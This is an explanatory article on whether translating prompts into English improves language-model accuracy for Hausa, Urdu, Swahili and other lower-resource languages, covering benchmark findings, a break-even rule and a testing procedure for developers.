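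Translation errors are harder to notice than a reply in the wrong language. *Abincin ba shi da daɗi* is Hausa for "the food is not tasty". Many people type *ba shi* as one word, but *bashi* means credit, which changes the meaning to "food bought on credit is tasty". A Hausa reader would work out the intended meaning from the context. If a translation system doesn't, the model receives a clear English sentence about credit, with no sign of the error.

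### What translation did for older models

Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues proposed the fourth procedure, called "self-translate", in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023). The model translates the question into English, then answers its own translation in a new prompt. This improved results even though no outside system added any information. Models of that period evidently could not use all of their ability when asked directly in another language.

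Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, compared seven ways of prompting on six benchmarks. Their main models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, so the results are dated, but they show how much accuracy depends on the translator. The table gives accuracy on the MGSM school mathematics problems. The lower-resource languages are Swahili, Thai, Bengali and Telugu.

| Procedure | GPT-3.5, higher-resource | GPT-3.5, lower-resource | Llama 2, higher-resource | Llama 2, lower-resource |
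|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native question, steps in the same language | 65.1% | 27.1% | 35.5% | 5.6% |
| Native question, steps in English | 70.5% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 7.0% |
| Model translates, then solves | 70.4% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 8.4% |
| NLLB translates (an open translation model) | 65.6% | 54.1% | 46.5% | 39.7% |
| Google Translate translates | 74.7% | 72.7% | 55.5% | 50.0% |

Llama 2 could solve many of the school mathematics problems in English but could not understand them in Telugu or Swahili, so asking it to translate them first hardly helped. Using Google Translate raised its accuracy from 7% to 50%. GPT-3.5 handled the languages better, but it also gained far more from Google's translations than from its own. With Google's translations, it did almost as well on the lower-resource languages as on the higher-resource ones, which suggests that translation into English was already good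 enough for these problems in all four languages.

In the higher-resource languages, GPT-3.5 scored about 5 points lower with NLLB's translations than when it reasoned in English about the original question. It was good enough at German and Spanish that a mediocre translation lowered its accuracy.

Writing the instructions in English and leaving the content in its original language worked better than translation on some tasks. When GPT-3.5 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another in the lower-resource languages, it scored 61.8% with this approach and 59.1% with Google's translations. This approach also produced slightly better summaries.

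These benchmarks probably overstate how well translation works, because most of them were first written in English. Translating a Swahili MGSM problem into English produces something close to the original wording, but a question that a Swahili speaker makes up has no English original.

Liu and colleagues therefore also tried real requests from ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They took up to 100 requests in each of ten languages and gave the models each one twice, once as written and once translated into English by Google Translate, with the reply translated back. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. For Llama 2, translation won more often than it lost in every language. For GPT-3.5, the original request got the better answer 45% of the time in Chinese and the translation 25%. In Vietnamese, the original did better 17% of the time and the translation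 41%. In each of the other eight languages, the difference was small enough that chance could explain it.

The best choice depended on the model as well as the language. On Chinese mathematics problems, translating the problem into English with Google Translate and reasoning step by step raised Llama 2's accuracy by 16 points over answering directly in Chinese. For Qwen1.5-72B, which has much stronger Chinese, the gain was only 2.8 points. Qwen scored 83.2% when it reasoned in Chinese about the original problem, compared with 81.6% with translation.

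### Translating only some of the prompt

A developer can also translate the instructions and leave the passage alone, or the reverse. Mondshine and colleagues, whose combinations of prompt languages came up earlier, compared the best mixture for each language with the two simple extremes. These are the scores for GPT-3.5, with the figures for the extremes worked out from the percentage improvements they report:

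| Task | All in the source language | All in English | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a Hausa text (F1) | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Comparing sentences in Urdu (accuracy) | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Finding an answer in a Hindi passage (F1) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

(F1 combines the share of correct items that the model found with the share of its items that were correct.)

The researchers conclude that translating only part of the prompt consistently beats translating all or none of it. But their "best mixture" is whichever of up to 24 combinations scored highest, and that score comes from the same 250 examples used to choose it. For a score near 50%, the standard error on 250 examples is about 3 points. If 12 prompts were equally good, the luckiest would score up to 5 points above their average. That is as large as the gain over full translation in Urdu, but the gain in Hausa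 is far too large to be explained by luck.

The Hindi result shows a more mechanical problem, because the correct answer was a phrase copied from the Hindi passage. If the whole prompt is in English, the model can find the right phrase, but translating it back may produce different Hindi words, which the marking program penalizes. The same problem occurred in other Indian languages. In Malayalam, full translation scored about 0.07 and the best mixture scored 0.49.

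It is therefore better to leave a text untranslated when the answer has to quote it, as with names, dates, addresses and contract clauses. For summaries in low-resource languages, however, GPT-3.5 usually did better when it wrote in English and software translated the result, presumably because it wrote so poorly in those languages. Gemini 1.0 and Mixtral, the study's other general-purpose models, showed no clear pattern on summaries, so the advice on summaries may not apply to other models.

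Tiwari, Oko-odion and Nwokocha (2026) compare five prompting strategies for the sentence-comparison task in Swahili, Yoruba and Hausa. These include a form of self-translation, a prompt with information about the script, and a prompt written specifically for the language. They test two models, Llama3.2-3B and Gemma3-4B, that are small enough to run on modest hardware. The study is therefore relevant to a developer who needs a cheap local model for Hausa, but a ranking of prompts for models this small is a poor guide to prompting Claude or GPT.

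### Why local questions are different

A weak model's main difficulty with a mathematics problem in Swahili is reading it, and a good English translation removes that difficulty without changing the problem. Small Qwen models recovered most of the accuracy they lost in Swahili when researchers gave them the English version of each problem.

A question about a proverb can lose its meaning in translation. Liu and colleagues give an example from a Swahili school exam, in which pupils complete a saying that contrasts an open hand, which stands for generosity, with something else. Even someone who knew the proverb could not answer the English version. It loses the contrast because the missing item now stands for "kindness", and its four options include "long dragon", "sedation" and "smallpox".

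On exam questions about language and social science, translation still helped Llama 2 in every language Liu and colleagues tested. Its Swahili, for example, was so poor that even a flawed English translation was easier for it to answer. But on the Chinese exams, translation lowered the accuracy of Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, which are both strong in Chinese. Local subject matter is therefore a reason to avoid translation only if the model reads the language reasonably well.

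Local questions are also common. GPT-4o classified 30% to 74% of the ShareGPT requests, depending on the language, as needing some knowledge of the local culture. A model's classifications are only a rough guide, but even 30% is a much larger share than in a set of translated mathematics problems.

Even a perfect translation can lower accuracy, because models don't always retrieve in one language what they learned in another. A model may answer a question about a Pakistani poet less accurately in English than in Urdu if most of its training text about the poet was in Urdu. This fits the newer results in which strong models scored higher on original questions than on English translations, especially when the questions depended on local knowledge.

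Translation also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, a perfect translation of the Hausa questions would have added only about 5 points on Nigerian statistics, but about 14 on the matching British and American ones, because the models had learned more of those answers. Leaving the question in a Nigerian language and asking only for the answer in English barely helped, with the largest gain, in Yorùbá, being 1.9 points.

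The gap in local knowledge varies by subject. Afolabi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5 English questions about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of the questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about official statistics. The researchers suggest giving models access to the official tables. For someone who needs Nigeria's fertility rate, pasting in the relevant page of the survey report will help far more than changing the language of the question.

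### A break-even rule

Whether translation pays depends on four quantities. Let E be the model's accuracy on questions in English, N its accuracy when asked directly in the user's language, D its accuracy on questions that translation has damaged, and t the share of questions that survive translation with their meaning intact. The expected accuracy after translation is

t × E + (1 − t) × D

This is higher than N only if

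t > (N − D) / (E − D)

In an invented example, a model scores 90% in English, 80% when asked directly in Urdu, and 30% on questions damaged by translation into English. Translating the questions into English improves accuracy only if more than (80 − 30) / (90 − 30), or about 83%, of them are translated without damage. If 90% are, expected accuracy is 84%, which is 4 points higher than asking in Urdu, but if only 70% are, it falls to 72%, which is 8 points lower.

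As a model improves in the user's language, N approaches E and the translation has to be almost perfect. The rule can be applied to the medical scores from HealMed, described earlier, if one assumes that the models would get 25% of damaged questions right:

| Model and language | English | Asked directly | Share of questions that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, Zulu | 83.3% | 27.7% | 5% |
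| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, Swahili | 83.3% | 66.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Zulu | 87.7% | 73.0% | 77% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, Zulu | 90.3% | 84.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, Swahili | 86.7% | 86.7% | 100% |

Almost any translation would improve Qwen3-32B's accuracy in Zulu. GPT-5.4 would gain nothing in Swahili, even from a perfect translation. Any errors in the test's own Zulu and Swahili translations would lower N, the measured accuracy in the user's language, and make translating prompts look more useful than it is.

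The rule assumes that translation damages easy and hard questions equally often. Long or colloquial questions are probably harder both to translate and to answer, so the questions translated intact would be easier than average. A damaged question may also still be partly answerable, since a model can often guess that "smallpox" doesn't belong in a list of proverb endings. Both errors make the rule underestimate the benefit of translating, so a result close to the threshold should be checked with a direct test.

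The reply may need translating too. If a share s of the replies is translated correctly and the rest become wrong, expected accuracy is s times the figure above. With s at 95%, the threshold in the Urdu example rises from 83% to about 90%. Replies that are just a number or an option letter avoid this loss.

### How well current models translate

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure translation quality by round trips. A model translates an English text into another language and then back, and a judge model compares the two English texts. The method doesn't require a human translation or a judge model that can process the other language, such as Hausa.

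*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) makes the task harder by sending 200 texts through four languages in a row. The African chain runs from English to Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic and back to English. The South Asian chain goes through Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi. None of the eight chains includes Urdu. The judge subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it scores at least 80.

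The last column gives a rough estimate of the share passing each of the five translations in the African chain. It is the fifth root of the share passing all five, which assumes that the translations are equally difficult and fail independently.

| Model | South Asian chain | African chain | Implied pass rate per translation, African chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 95.5% | 78.5% | 95% |
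| Gemma-4-31B | 90.0% | 60.0% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning on | 77.0% | 41.0% | 84% |
| GLM-5, reasoning on | 74.0% | 30.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning on | 45.5% | 8.5% | 61% |

The steps are not equal, and small errors can add up to a failure that no single step would have caused. A translation can also pass without preserving the question, because a text with four major errors still passes, and one changed number can ruin a mathematics problem. The last column is therefore only a rough guide to t. It still suggests that the best translators are good enough for a weak model in Hausa, and that the weaker models in the table should not translate their own questions if a better system is available.

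Skorobogat and colleagues observe that when a text is translated from English into another language and back, any loss of meaning usually occurs in the first step. GPT-3 was also worse at translating from English than into English in 2020. Low round-trip scores are therefore mainly a warning about replies, instructions and documents that a model translates into Hausa, and are weaker evidence of how well it would translate a Hausa question into English.

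There is less direct evidence about translation into English, but it is more encouraging. Mondshine and colleagues scored Google Translate on 91 languages, apparently translating into English, and found an average quality of 0.75 for high-resource languages and 0.73 for low-resource ones. An automatic measure like theirs can miss a wrong number or an omitted "not". GPT-3.5's nearly equal mathematics scores with Google's translations are stronger evidence, because they depend on whether the translations preserved the meaning.

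*M-GATE* comes from RWS TrainAI, the AI-data business of the translation company RWS, which has a commercial interest in showing where models still need human linguists. The benchmark appeared in August 2026 and covers 53 models. Each round trip goes through one of 29 languages, which include Arabic, Nepali and Kinyarwanda but not Hausa or Urdu. Judge models from three companies score the results, and the developers also compared these judges with professional annotators. They found that translation was much worse in low-resource languages, but that the gap was narrowing with successive model releases.

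Reasoning reliably improved translation in *M-GATE*, but in the other benchmark, Skorobogat and colleagues found that it helped some models and made others worse, especially on informal text. Slang, idioms and casual messages were the hardest category in their test, with an average of 31% of informal texts passing, compared with 53% of all texts. Many questions to chatbots are informal, so a translation system may damage more of them than its scores on formal text suggest.

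A model asked to check its own Hausa may miss mistakes. *M-GATE* also tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.36, and the models accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected grammatical ones. Linguists had picked sentences that at least two of five test models misjudged, so the score understates how well models do on ordinary text. The result is still a reason to have a Hausa speaker read anything important.

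Native speakers find translation errors that someone working from the English text could easily miss. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), native speakers checked prompts that software had translated from English into Swahili. The software had translated "mixed-race" literally instead of using the Swahili word *chotara*, and invented the word "Msikh" for a Sikh, whom Swahili speakers call *Mkalasinga*. A developer who translates English instructions into the user's language risks making the same kind of mistake for every user.

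### Writing in English as a second language

People often advise users to write to chatbots in English. A user who learned English at school then becomes the translator, and the break-even rule applies to them too. Their t is the share of questions they can put into English without losing or changing anything that matters. A doctor trained in English may manage this for nearly all medical questions, but a patient who can describe a pain precisely in Hausa may only be able to call it "bad pain" in English.

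The quality of the English matters even when the meaning is clear. Research published in September 2026 found that less fluent English prompts get poorer responses. English benchmarks use well-edited questions, so their scores overstate how much someone less fluent in English would gain by switching to it. If a model scores only 1 or 2 points higher in English, that person is probably better off writing in fluent Hausa or Urdu.

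A user who isn't sure which language to use can write the question in their own and add any English technical terms they know. They can also ask the model to restate the question before it answers. A Hausa speaker, for example, can catch a misreading in a Hausa restatement that they might miss in an English one.

### A procedure for Hausa and Urdu

A Hausa or Urdu speaker using one of the strongest current models is usually better off asking in their own language, because the accuracy gap with English is likely to be a few points at most and they can read the whole reply. With a small or older model, English or a good translation app is the better first choice for mathematics, science and other general subjects. Questions about local customs, literature or the language itself are better left untranslated, unless the model's replies show that it can barely read the language.

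Important questions are worth asking in both languages. Different answers suggest that at least one is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence that both are right, because the model may lack the fact in every language, as with the Nigerian statistics. Medical doses, legal deadlines and official figures need checking against a document or with a qualified person, whether or not the answers match.

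A developer should test the options on the service's own questions:

1. Collect about 200 questions from real users, with answers from someone who knows the subject. Keep their spelling and script, including Urdu in Latin letters if users type it.
2. Mark each question as general or local before running any model.
3. Run the same model on three versions: everything in the user's language, English instructions with the original question, and a translation into English. Use the same settings and a reply limit generous enough for Urdu's longer token counts.
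4. Count invalid answers separately, and compare the versions question by question.
5. Have a bilingual reader check a random sample of the translated questions and replies.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model or the translation system changes.

Ready-made questions can help with the first step. According to CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling*, the organisation and the company Gooey created agricultural test sets for language models in twelve languages, including Hausa and Urdu. A farming service could use such a set to supplement its own questions but not replace them, since its users may ask about different crops in different words.

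Reading translations is a slow way to estimate t. Even after a reviewer checks 50 questions and finds that 46 survived translation, the 95% interval for t runs from about 81% to 97%, which includes the 83% threshold in the earlier example. Comparing the answers directly is usually more informative, because it also shows whether translation errors affected them.

Suppose the test produces these invented results for 200 questions:

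| | Right only when translated | Right only when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| 150 general questions | 20 | 3 |
| 50 local questions | 2 | 5 |
| All 200 questions | 22 | 8 |

Translation yields 14 more correct answers, a gain of 7 percentage points. By McNemar's test, a split as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur by chance only about one time in 60, so the developer has good reason to translate the general questions. Translation does worse on the local questions, but seven disagreements are too few to be sure. The next step is to collect more local questions and leave them untranslated in the meantime.
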